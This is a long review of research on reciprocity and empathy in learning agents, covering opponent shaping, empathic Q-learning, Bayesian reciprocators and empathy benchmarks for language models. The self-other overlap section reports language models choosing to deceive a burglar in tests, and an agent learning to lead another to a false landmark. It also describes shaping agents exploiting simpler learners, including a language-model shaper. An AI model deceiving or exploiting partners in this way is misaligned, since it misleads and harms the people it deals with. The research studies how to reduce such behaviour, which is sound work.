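A selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to take mostly its own coins. It took its own coins about as often as a selfish learner paired with MFOS did, but reached that level after 32,000 steps of play instead of 512,000. These figures appear to count steps in a single game, although each agent trained on 2,048 games in parallel, so the total experience was much larger in both cases.

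The learner also kept collecting coins at close to the best possible pace when its partner was a Reciprocator, but collected far fewer with MFOS. A learner can therefore have a high percentage of own-colour coins just because it has learned to collect fewer coins overall, so the Reciprocator's result is the better evidence of cooperation.

Two Reciprocators quickly learned to leave each other's coins alone and averaged a reward of about 8 per 32 steps. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues cite about 2 for LOLA with a fitted model of its opponent. They took that figure from the original LOLA work without rerunning the method, so some of the difference may come from the training set-up.

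### Why cooperation rises and falls

When Zhou and colleagues trained a Reciprocator and a selfish learner on sampled games of the prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator's cooperation repeatedly rose and fell. This happened because value influence compares an act with the player's average behaviour, so a player who reliably helps receives almost no credit for helping.

With their payoffs, cooperation is always worth 2 points to the other player. Counting only the present round, the partner's influence on the Reciprocator is:

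| Partner's rate of cooperation | Influence when it cooperates | Influence when it defects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| 95% | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | never happens |

At first, the selfish learner's behaviour varies and its influence is large, and the Reciprocator learns a cooperative form of tit-for-tat from the reciprocal reward. The selfish learner responds by cooperating more consistently. As its actions become predictable, its influence shrinks, and the Reciprocator gets little reciprocal reward for returning its help. The task reward then outweighs the reciprocal reward, and the Reciprocator starts to defect even though the selfish learner is still cooperating.

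The published formula gives a rough estimate of when this happens. Defecting gains the Reciprocator 1 point immediately. Cooperating instead increases its influence on the partner by 2, which, with a weight of 5, increases the reciprocal reward by 10 times the balance. The two gains are equal when the balance is 0.1. If a partner cooperates 95% of the time, a single cooperative act adds 0.1 to an empty balance. If the partner cooperates more often than that, one such act adds too little to offset the immediate gain from defecting. This estimate ignores later rounds, and an actual balance also reflects earlier acts.

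The exploitation eventually restores the signal. Each time the Reciprocator defects, it harms the partner and raises its own balance, so further harm reduces its reward. The partner also starts defecting more, and as its behaviour becomes less predictable, its influence grows again. The Reciprocator then goes back to cooperating, and the cycle repeats.

How long the signal lasts depends on how quickly the agent updates the averages it treats as normal behaviour. Zhou and colleagues update these only periodically, using stored experience. They explain that an adversary could easily manipulate averages that followed its latest behaviour too closely, since a worse policy would soon become the new standard. In the sampled prisoner's dilemma, the agent updated the averages every three episodes from one stored episode, so its memory was still short.

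Zhou and colleagues regard the fading signal as partly useful, because there is little point in continuing to influence a partner whose policy has stopped changing. However, the signal fades whether the policy stopped changing because the partner settled on cooperation or because it ignores how others treat it. A partner that always defects also has no influence by this measure, so it creates no negative balance. The Reciprocator can still learn to defect against it, but a selfish learner would learn to do the same from the task reward alone.

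The oscillation is a serious weakness for stable cooperation. The agent cooperates while it is changing its partner's behaviour, then exploits the partner once that behaviour has changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the effects of reciprocation over many episodes and adjusting the weight of the reward during training. A designer could also keep a fixed standard of normal behaviour, as approximate Markov tit-for-tat does with its cooperative policy, but this would again require knowing what cooperation looks like in the game.

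### Whether the reward changes the game

Two agents that both receive a reciprocal reward no longer play for the payoffs of the original game. If the added reward is large enough, cooperation may be the better move for each of them, in which case their success is weak evidence that the method can solve a social dilemma.

Zhou and colleagues raise this objection. In reply, they recorded the reciprocal reward of two Reciprocators during training in Coins and found that it soon fell to a negligible fraction of their total reward. By the time the agents cooperated, nearly all their reward came from the game.

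This reply is only partly convincing, since a reward can influence behaviour even when agents rarely receive it. If one Reciprocator unexpectedly took the other's coin, the other's balance would become negative and it could earn reward by retaliating. This prospect could sustain cooperation while the reciprocal reward stays near zero. A more direct test would be to remove the reciprocal reward from both agents and continue training, much as Eccles and colleagues removed the imitators from Cleanup, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one.

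The pairings with selfish learners provide better evidence, because the selfish learner's payoffs are unchanged. It cooperates because the Reciprocator has made cooperation more profitable within the original game. The Reciprocator still has altered incentives, but the experiment shows that it can change the behaviour of an agent without them.

### An independent test

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the Reciprocator against other learning methods in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They first tried to reproduce its influence on a selfish learner in the prisoner's dilemma. They failed in all eight runs using the formula from the Reciprocator paper, but succeeded in all eight using the code that Zhou and colleagues had released. The formula still explains the idea, but the code is a better starting point for using the method.

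Lee and colleagues then entered the released version in a tournament with Axelrod's payoffs, in which each pair of agents played 50 matches of 20 rounds and learned between matches. All eight opponents outscored it. Three of the pairings were:

| Opponent | Reciprocator's points per round | Opponent's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | 1.08 | 1.93 |
| MFOS | 1.55 | 2.61 |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | 2.47 | 2.72 |

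Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner either, but it falls behind by at most one unanswered defection per match. With these payoffs, that is 5 points in 20 rounds, or 0.25 points a round. The Reciprocator fell behind the selfish learner by 0.85 points a round and behind MFOS by 1.06. Both opponents therefore exploited it far more than they could have exploited tit-for-tat.

The result against the selfish learner differs sharply from the near-equal cooperation that Zhou and colleagues found. The tournament scores include the early matches, before either agent had learned much, and the selfish learner calculated its improvements exactly. Lee and colleagues also kept the original weight of 5, although the payoffs were different. Doubling every payoff in a game doubles the task reward but quadruples the reciprocal reward, because the reciprocal reward multiplies two influences. A weight that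 works in one version of the prisoner's dilemma may therefore be wrong for another.

Lack of information is unlikely to explain why other methods beat the Reciprocator. It received its opponent's policy and payoffs, and played 2,048 unscored practice matches before each update. Most of the methods that beat it had less information.

The Reciprocator ranked first in Chicken, a game in which each player can swerve or drive straight. If both drive straight, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. Against MFOS, the Reciprocator earned 0.82 and MFOS earned 3.23. These scores suggest that the Reciprocator usually swerved, which avoided crashes but let MFOS exploit it. It ranked first because agents that refused to swerve scored poorly.

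The Reciprocator came last in Stag Hunt, where players earn the most if they all choose a risky option, but a player who chooses it alone gets nothing. Two Reciprocators playing each other also did worse than pairs using any other method. A reward for returning help does not necessarily get two cautious players to take the first risk.

The Reciprocator also came last in Coins, but this result is hard to interpret. The agents had only 16 episodes to learn, whereas in the original experiments the Reciprocator's effect appeared after about 25. Lee and colleagues could not confirm that effect in a separate check, because a pair of selfish learners also passed the researchers' threshold for success in one of two control runs.

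### Shaping for self-interest and for reputation

DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method, won the prisoner's dilemma tournament. They trained a second network to discover a rule for updating the agent's policy, rather than designing a reciprocal reward. The network was trained to maximise the agent's return over a whole series of matches, and it learned by meeting selfish learners, fixed strategies and copies of itself. During play, the rule uses only the agent's payoffs and the matches the agent has observed.

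Two copies of DUOS learned to cooperate and averaged 2.93 points a round, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. Against a selfish learner, DUOS averaged 3.96 points and its partner 0.90. By the end, the selfish learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues also reran each series of matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The selfish learner then cooperated in 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS kept changing its behaviour.

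Zhou and colleagues had warned that shaping agents may cooperate with their equals while exploiting simpler learners, and DUOS clearly shows this pattern. The reciprocal reward at least penalises a Reciprocator for harming a partner it owes, but the oscillation shows that the penalty can come late.

Researchers have since applied opponent shaping to language models. One experiment in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) used matching pennies, a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two ordinary learning agents averaged close to zero. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper averaged 0.99 and its opponent −0.99. Players cannot cooperate in this game, so the result is exploitation. Giving an agent the shaper's additional information about past play was not enough to produce the effect.

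The Reciprocator tracks its balance with each partner separately, which suits direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. An act may change an agent's reputation with many others, whose responses affect its own reward only later, so it is hard to credit that reward to the act. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an agent that learns models of the others' policies from public observations. The agent uses these models to calculate how a change in its behaviour would affect its future reward through its reputation. The method adjusts both how the agent acts and how it publicly rates others, without any intrinsic reward.

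## Making the partner's welfare part of what the agent values

A Reciprocator with a balance of zero loses no reciprocal reward by harming its partner. Other designers build concern for the partner into how the agent values every outcome. They then have to stop selfish partners from exploiting that concern.

### Valuing the other's place as one's own

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) wanted a robot to avoid hurting bystanders whom its designer forgot to include in the reward. The robot has no information about what others want, but it has learned what is good and bad for itself, so it estimates how well it would do in the other agent's place.

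The agent learns two sets of Q-values. It learns the first from its own reward in the usual way. It uses the second to choose its actions, and trains it towards a weighted average:

empathic value of an act = *β* × (own reward + *γ* × own best Q-value in the next situation) + (1 − *β*) × *γ* × own best Q-value in the next situation with places swapped

Here *γ* is the discount factor and *β* sets how selfish the agent is. At *β* = 1 the agent is an ordinary selfish learner, and at *β* = 0 it considers only its estimate of the other's welfare. Both of the best Q-values come from the first, selfish set, so the swapped term measures what a selfish copy of the agent could expect in the other's place.

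In the first experiment, a robot shared a grid with a cat that moved at random. When they collided, whichever had been above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned 1 point for each step it survived, up to 500 steps. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which removed the only danger on the grid. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually managed to survive without harming the cat.

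In the second, a robot and a randomly moving human collected nine batteries. The first battery each collected was worth 1 point, and each further battery was worth 0.1 less than the one before. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4 points, whereas the pair earns 7.4 in total if they split the batteries five and four. The rewards were most equal at *β* = 0.5. At *β* = 0.25, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human.

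Bussmann and colleagues programmed the swap by hand, and it worked even when the cat was out of the robot's sight. The robot also assumes that others want what it wants. In their example, a robot earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat. A later design, *EMOTE* (2023), instead infers the other agent's reward from its behaviour, then trains on a weighted sum of the two agents' rewards.

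### Why unconditional concern invites exploitation

The cat and the human moved at random, so neither could learn to exploit the robot. To see what a selfish partner could do, suppose an agent knows its partner's payoffs exactly and plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoff values. The agent weights its own payoff by *β* and its partner's by 1 − *β*.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
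|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperating | 3 | 5(1 − *β*) |
| Value of defecting | 5*β* | 1 |
| Cooperating is better if | *β* < 0.6 | *β* < 0.8 |

Below 0.6, the agent cooperates whatever its partner does, so a partner that always defects gets 5 points every round. Training on the group's total reward has the same weakness.

When *β* is between 0.6 and 0.8, an agent that correctly predicts its partner's move defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, so its reciprocity index is −1. With these payoffs, an agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and the defector gains 4, while an agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 and the cooperator gains 3. An agent with a fixed concern for others therefore has more reason to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. No value of *β* makes the agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so its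 concern has to depend on how the partner behaves.

### Concern in proportion to belief

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), propose an agent that cares about others only as far as it believes they care in the same way. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator, though it is unrelated to the Reciprocator of Zhou and colleagues. It chooses the action with the highest value:

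value = own payoff + sum over the others of (their payoff × belief that they are also Bayesian Reciprocators)

Suppose I can give up 1 point so that you gain 3. If my belief that you are a Bayesian Reciprocator is *B*, giving is worth 3*B* − 1 to me, so I give when *B* is above 1/3. That threshold is the ratio of my loss to your gain, and Wolfe and Plotkin found the same threshold for a partner's reciprocity index. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the starting belief at 0.5, so the agent begins by giving.

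The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each type of player by the chance that this type would have acted as observed, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the basic version there are two other types, a selfish player that values only its own payoff and an altruist that always values everyone's payoff equally. Players make mistakes at a rate of 2.5% in the main experiments.

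The table below applies this rule to Bob, a Bayesian Reciprocator who is judging Alice. Each of the last four rows starts from the same initial beliefs.

| What Alice does | Bayesian Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Gives on the first move | 66% | 0.4% | 33% |
| Refuses on the first move | 2% | 96% | 1% |
| Refuses after Bob refused | 66% | 33% | 0.4% |
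| Gives after Bob refused | 2% | 1% | 96% |

An unprovoked refusal suggests that Alice is selfish. But if Bob refused first, her refusal is what a Bayesian Reciprocator would do, so Bob becomes more confident that she is one.

To make this distinction, Bob needs to know what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that both players know they saw the same events. Bob can then assume that Alice believes what an outside observer would believe after seeing only the events they both saw.

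The last row shows a less attractive result. Alice has helped Bob even though he refused to help her, so he concludes that she is an altruist. Because he values only his own type, he stops helping her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the agent as a "parochial cooperator". This parochialism probably helps it survive in a population. Unconditional cooperators can spread among tit-for-tat players and leave the population open to defectors, but Bayesian Reciprocators earn more than the altruists they identify.

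### How the Bayesian Reciprocator did in tournaments

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations in which players tend to copy the types that earn the most. In one set of simulations, every interaction was a new game with randomly drawn costs, benefits and numbers of options. Strategies like tit-for-tat can't be used in these games because no option is labelled as cooperation.

When the same pairs met repeatedly in private, Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type if each pair played at least three rounds, while selfish players were the most common in shorter games. In games of nine rounds, Bayesian Reciprocators outcompeted selfish players as long as the error rate was below 30%.

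The same agent also supported indirect reciprocity. When players never met the same partner twice, Bayesian Reciprocators took over once others could observe enough of the interactions. If everyone observed everything, cooperation survived even when more than 20% of actions were mistakes. Cooperation was much more sensitive to errors of perception, which break the assumption that everyone has seen the same events. Selfish players won once observers misperceived 7.5% of actions.

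In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator competed with constant defection, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat, a generous tit-for-tat, an extortion strategy and two other well-known strategies. It was the most common type under nearly all conditions tested. Cooperation broke down without it when errors exceeded 10%, but survived at two to three times that rate when it was present. A single defection has little effect on a belief built up over many rounds of cooperation, so the agent forgives late mistakes more readily than early ones.

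The simulations select among predefined types, so they show that the strategy can spread but not that a learning agent would discover it. Each Bayesian Reciprocator also starts with a list of all the types in its tournament, and its update rule suggests that a partner whose type is not on the list could exploit it.

Suppose Bob's list contains only the three types in the table, and Alice alternates between giving and refusing, starting with giving. Her first gift raises Bob's belief in her from 50% to 66%. Bob treats her refusal in the next round as a possible mistake, so his belief falls back to exactly 50% and he keeps giving. If each can give up 1 point to give the other 3 in every round, Alice averages 2.5 points a round, more than the 2 she would get if both always gave.

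This weakness may disappear if the list includes alternation. The Bayesian Reciprocator still did best among cooperative types when Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues added every fixed strategy that depends only on the previous round, including alternation. But a designer can't list every strategy an unfamiliar partner might use.

### Adding or subtracting the partner's value

The method of Morri and colleagues, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, does not need a list of types. Their agent switches between a cooperative and a harmful policy, as described in an earlier section, and derives both from a single Q-function. It swaps the players' seats, much as Empathic Deep Q-Learning does:

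cooperative Q-value = *Q*(situation, my act, partner's act) + *α* × *Q*(situation, partner's predicted act, my act)

harmful Q-value = *Q*(situation, my act, partner's act) − *α* × *Q*(situation, partner's predicted act, my act)

The second term estimates the partner's gain by swapping the positions of the agent's act and the partner's predicted act. A separate network predicts how the partner would respond to each act the agent is considering. The weight *α* can differ between the two formulas.

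In Morri and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. When only the current round counts, a selfish player gains 1 point by defecting, whatever its partner does. With *α* = 1, defecting lowers the cooperative Q-value by 2 and raises the harmful one by 4. The harmful policy has a stronger incentive to defect than a selfish player because it also gains from its partner's loss.

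The method changes the Q-value that guides the policy but not the reward. The Q-function still learns only from the agent's own task reward, so it still estimates the agent's own return, and one function can serve both policies. However, while the agent follows the cooperative policy, it gives up some of its own return to benefit its partner, much as it would if the designer had changed its reward.

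The agent switches when a running tally of its partner's shortfalls from cooperation passes a threshold. It updates the tally at each step:

tally(now) = the larger of 0 and tally(before) + shortfall

The shortfall is how much less the agent gains than it would with a cooperative partner. The agent assumes that such a partner would follow the agent's own cooperative policy. The agent resets the tally to zero each time it switches to the harmful policy.

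Because the tally can't fall below zero, a partner can't build up credit through good behaviour to offset later defections. With the Bayesian Reciprocator a partner can, because the agent's confidence in a partner grows with each cooperative act. The Bayesian Reciprocator therefore handles mistakes better, but a patient exploiter can take more advantage of it.

### Results in four games

Two copies of the agent, playing each other using only the cooperative policy, reached the highest possible total reward in three simple games, even when the two players had different payoffs. QMIX, a method that trains agents on their total reward, did not reach the highest total in any of the three symmetric versions.

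Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the simple games were Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt together get 4 points each, but one who hunts alone loses a point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player therefore gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other, until both name 2.

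Morri and colleagues then paired the agent with a selfish learner in these games and in CleanUp-Lite.

| Game | Best total | Two selfish learners | Cooperative policy only | Switching, learned during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 4.4 (agent 0.7, partner 3.7) | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 6.7 (agent 2.9, partner 3.8) | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 13.4 (agent 4.9, partner 8.5) | 16.8 |
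| CleanUp-Lite | not given | 14 | 18 | 16 |

The cooperative policy's unconditional concern for its partner puts the agent at a disadvantage against a selfish learner. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the agent earned little more than half as much as its partner, and the pair did no better than two selfish learners. Switching policies raised the pair's total in all three simple games. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the total reached 19.3 when the agent had learned both policies beforehand, so learning them during play lowered the total in that game.

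In CleanUp-Lite, switching led the selfish partner to remove 189 units of dirt, compared with 160 when the agent always cooperated. But the agent also fired its beam about twice as often, and the total was lower. Punishment suits games where the main problem is exploitation, but CleanUp-Lite also requires the players to coordinate their work.

The selfish learner in these experiments was not a dedicated exploiter. The method also handles only two players so far. In a larger group, the agent would have to work out which player caused a loss before it could punish them.

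### Whether concern could arise without a designer

In all these methods, a designer adds the concern for others. Such concern might instead arise as a side effect of how an agent learns to predict reward, but this hypothesis is speculative.

An agent can't experience every situation it might imagine, so it learns a reward model that predicts how rewarding a situation would be. The reward model works from the agent's internal representation of the world. An efficient representation would use much the same concept of pain for "I am in pain" and "you are in pain", because learning two separate concepts would take more memory and data. A reward model that has learned to predict low reward when the agent is in pain may therefore also predict low reward when its partner is in pain, even though the agent's true reward is purely selfish.

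Critics object that prediction errors would train away the agent's concern for its partner. Suppose a reward model adds one weight for "someone is eating chocolate" and another for "it is me". If the agent has only seen itself eat, the model might split a reward of 1 evenly between the two weights. It then predicts 0.5 when the agent sees its partner eat, but the agent receives nothing. After enough such errors, the weights reach the only values that fit both cases, 0 for "someone is eating chocolate" and 1 for "it is me", so the model predicts reward only when the agent itself eats.

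Proponents accept that this happens to some extent, since people become less sensitive to things they see often. They suggest that other processes maintain the response in humans, for example by producing a real reward or penalty depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. They also concede that strong training pressure could remove the effect in an AI system, and see the effect as a starting point that designers could strengthen.

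This reply gives up much of the original claim, because the lasting concern now depends on an additional mechanism. That mechanism would also have to serve as a reciprocity signal, since shared representation alone makes the agent respond to an exploiter's pain as it does to a friend's. Proponents cite the finding that rats will refuse to press a lever that gives them food if it also shocks another rat, but evolution favouring concern for others directly could also explain this behaviour.

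### Training a model to represent others like itself

A designer can also train for shared representation directly. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) did this with language models, aiming to reduce deception. They drew on neuroscience research in which unusually altruistic people showed more similar brain responses to their own distress and to other people's.

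Self-other overlap fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal it, and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training reduces the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the two prompts at one chosen layer.

In the test, the model's goal is to steal an expensive item, and Bob asks which room the item is in. Carauleanu and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the room with the cheap item. They trained each model five times and tested each trained version on 250 examples.

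| Model | Deceptive before | When told to be honest | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

General ability fell slightly in the two larger models. All three models could still usually distinguish their own knowledge from Bob's. In a separate test of where Bob believed an object was, the two smaller models stayed at 100% and the largest fell to 95.2%.

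The change carried over well to new scenarios in the larger models, but less reliably in Mistral, the smallest. In a treasure hunt with different wording, deception fell to zero in Gemma and CalmeRys but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In an escape-room scenario, Mistral's deception rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%.

The results are about deception, and it is less clear that they show concern for Bob. A model suggesting a room to itself would presumably name the one with the expensive item. Training it to process the two prompts alike could teach it to give Bob the same answer without making it value his welfare. Critics also worry that too much overlap would make a model confuse its own wishes with other people's, so that when asked to make you a sandwich, it might make one for itself. The test of Bob's beliefs only partly addresses this worry, because it doesn't cover what Bob wants.

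Carauleanu and colleagues also ran a small reinforcement-learning experiment. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent that didn't know tended to follow the blue agent. The blue agent earned extra reward when the red agent was near the false landmark, so it learned to lead the red agent there. After fine-tuning, the blue agent behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though deception was still rewarded.

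Here the training pushed the blue agent's activations to be similar whether or not the red agent was in view, which encourages the blue agent to act as if it were alone. An agent that ignores its partner won't set a trap, but it won't return help or respond to harm either. The experiment therefore offers little evidence about cooperation. Neither test measured whether a partner could exploit the more honest model, although in the burglar scenario the honest answer gives a thief what he wants.

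### A proposal for intrinsic kindness

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (Hewson, 2024) defines kindness as the motivation to maximise another individual's reward, and proposes training language models to have it. The paper presents an algorithm but no experiments.

The model replies to a person, then writes the reply it expects from them. It swaps the names on the messages, so that the person's part appears as its own, and uses its own reward function to estimate how rewarding the exchange was for the person. Training then increases this estimated reward.

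Hewson acknowledges that the method assumes others want what the model wants, which will often be false. Another risk is that, because the model writes the person's reply, training meant to make the model kinder could also make its simulated people easier to please.

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, partly addresses this by dividing the model into modules. One module chooses what to say and learns from reward, while another predicts what people will say and learns only from its prediction errors. This design is also untested, and Hewson leaves open how the model would infer what other people find rewarding.

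The longer proposal also extends kindness from one person to everyone the model knows of. This matters because a model that maximises only its user's reward has no reason to refuse when the user asks it to harm someone else. But neither version makes kindness depend on how people behave. Both therefore have the weakness of any fixed concern for others, which is that a selfish person who asks for more than a fair share has the same claim on the model as a person who cooperates.

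## Defining and measuring empathy in machines

Several designs in the previous section use the term "empathy" from psychology, where it covers at least three different things. A machine can have one of them without the others, so a model rewarded on the wrong measure may learn to sound caring without learning to help.

### Three meanings of empathy

Cognitive empathy means working out what someone else feels, affective empathy means sharing the feeling, and empathic concern means being moved to help. Williams and Rosman (2025) tested language models for cognitive and affective empathy in *Heartificial Intelligence*.

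Suppose Ana panics before giving a talk. A rival notices and prepares the hardest question he can think of, so he has cognitive empathy but no concern for her. Her friend starts to panic too and has to leave the room, so the friend shares her feeling but doesn't help. A technician sees that she is panicking, stays calm and offers her a later slot. He has cognitive empathy and concern without sharing her panic.

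A reward designer needs to give an agent an estimate of the other's welfare and a motive to act on it. In Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator, the estimate is the partner's expected return, and the reciprocal reward supplies the motive. Neither requires the agent to feel anything. Affective empathy, by contrast, raises the disputed question of machine feeling, because sharing someone's panic seems to involve feeling some panic oneself.

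Empathy alone doesn't produce reciprocity, since the technician might help Ana even if she had ruined his last event.

### Expression and function

Sceptics hold that a machine can express empathy but can't have it. One reason is the view, described by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, that language models exploit correlations in large collections of text without truly understanding it. On this view, a model writes "that must be hard" after bad news because people often do.

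Another reason is that a chatbot's sympathy doesn't show that you matter to it, because it gives everyone the same attention and gives up nothing to do so. When a friend listens to you for an hour, that does show you matter to them, because they could have spent the hour on something else.

Under a functional definition, a system has empathy to the extent that it tracks another's state, adjusts its behaviour to help, and continues when helping is to its own disadvantage, whether or not it feels anything. People can't observe one another's feelings directly either, so they judge a friend's empathy largely by this kind of behaviour. Li and colleagues take a similar approach to the narrower ability to infer mental states. They leave open whether models truly understand, but argue that researchers can still study how the models behave.

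The functional definition needs its condition about sacrifice, because a con artist also tracks feelings and can be very helpful for a while. So the sceptics' point about sacrifice is useful even to someone who rejects their conclusion.

The functional definition of empathy is enough for questions about cooperation. If an agent defects, its partner loses the same number of points whether or not the agent feels sorry. The sceptics' view matters more to someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort and wants another being to feel what they feel.

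### When a score measures what its name says

In psychology, a measure has construct validity if it accurately reflects the trait it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this standard to benchmarks, the sets of test questions used to compare language models. A model may score well because the questions were in its training data, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift its score considerably. Yet researchers often treat a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself.

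Kearns also shows that a measure can pick up the wrong trait. Some researchers have used the statistical methods behind human ability tests to infer a few underlying abilities from many benchmark scores, but the inferred abilities often reflected the size of the model. An empathy test could have the same fault. If larger models score higher, they may have more empathy, or they may just understand the questions better.

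A measure can be reliable, meaning consistent across raters or repeated tests, without being valid. Two teachers can agree perfectly on the length of every essay, but their agreement doesn't make length a measure of quality. An empathy score is valid if it rises with empathy rather than with politeness or model size, and if it predicts behaviour outside the test.

### Questionnaires

The simplest way to measure empathy is with a questionnaire. Williams and Rosman gave 11 language models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which has 16 statements about how often the respondent has certain feelings, such as excitement when someone else is excited. Total scores can range from 0 to 64. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while psychology undergraduates averaged about 44.5.

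Williams and Rosman conclude that the models have much less affective empathy than people, but the scores are hard to interpret. Half of the statements describe indifference, and agreeing with those lowers the score. A respondent who gave the same answer to all 16 statements would therefore get 32, more than twice GPT-4o's score.

Five models scored 0, which requires giving the most callous answer to every statement, unless the researchers counted missing answers as 0. Developers often train models not to claim feelings, and a model that replied "I'm an AI and don't have feelings" could get the same score as a callous person, even if its answer was accurate.

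Questionnaires can also overstate a model's empathy. Li and colleagues report that language models lean towards socially desirable answers and handle reverse-worded statements inconsistently.

A model's questionnaire answers may also not fit together as human answers do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Yu and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers to psychological questionnaires showed the human division between cognitive and affective empathy, though at a lower overall level, while a Llama-3 model's answers did not show this division. If a model's answers lack this structure, their total score may not mean what it would for a person.

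### Tests of inferring feelings

Tests of cognitive empathy have right and wrong answers, so they don't depend on how a model describes itself. Williams and Rosman used three such tests. The Strange Stories test has questions about characters who tell white lies, bluff, persuade or misunderstand one another. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding has descriptions of events, and the task is to identify what the person involved would feel. Seeing Emotions in the Eyes uses 48 images that show six emotions.

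| Test | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories, out of 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 |
| Emotional understanding, out of 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Emotions in the eyes, out of 1 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

According to Williams and Rosman, large language models consistently outperformed humans on cognitive empathy, but the table supports this less well than it first appears to. The best human group on Strange Stories were eight-year-olds, with no adults for comparison. On emotional understanding, only GPT-4o was clearly ahead of the psychology students. On the images, GPT-4o's lead over master's students was not statistically significant, and the other two models did worse than the students. Gemini recognised happiness only 6% of the time.

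The smallest models scored between 0.15 and 0.24 on emotional understanding, so the score may partly reflect general language ability, which would be consistent with Kearns's argument. Newer models have replaced all of these and may do better.

These tests also don't measure whether a model adapts to its partner, which a reciprocating agent needs to do. Li and colleagues discuss a distinction by Riemer and colleagues between two kinds of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and feel. A model shows literal theory of mind when it correctly predicts what a character in a story will do, and functional theory of mind when it adapts to the partner it is dealing with. Riemer and colleagues found that models could do well on the literal kind without doing well on the functional kind. Even a model with both might use them as Ana's rival did.

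### Ratings of empathic wording

Researchers can also ask raters to judge how much warmth or understanding a reply expresses. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) examined how consistently people and language models make these judgements, deliberately leaving aside empathy as a trait.

One study used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The conversations came from four datasets, each with its own rating scheme, with 21 questions in all. Three experts and three language models rated every conversation on the questions for its dataset, producing 3,150 ratings from each group. Crowdworkers, who are members of the public paid for small online tasks, supplied another 2,844.

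Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The table gives the median agreement between pairs of experts, then how closely Gemini 2.5 Pro and the crowdworkers each agreed with the experts' median rating.

| What the raters judged | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
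|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would make the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Communicates an understanding of the person's experience | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Gemini agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. The comparison probably favours Gemini slightly, because the median of three ratings is steadier than one expert's rating. The crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less and gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions.

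Experts agreed most about definite features of the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether a reply communicated understanding. Gemini did worst on replies that dismissed the person's emotions. If a designer used it to score another model's replies in training, it might fail to penalise some of the most hurtful ones.

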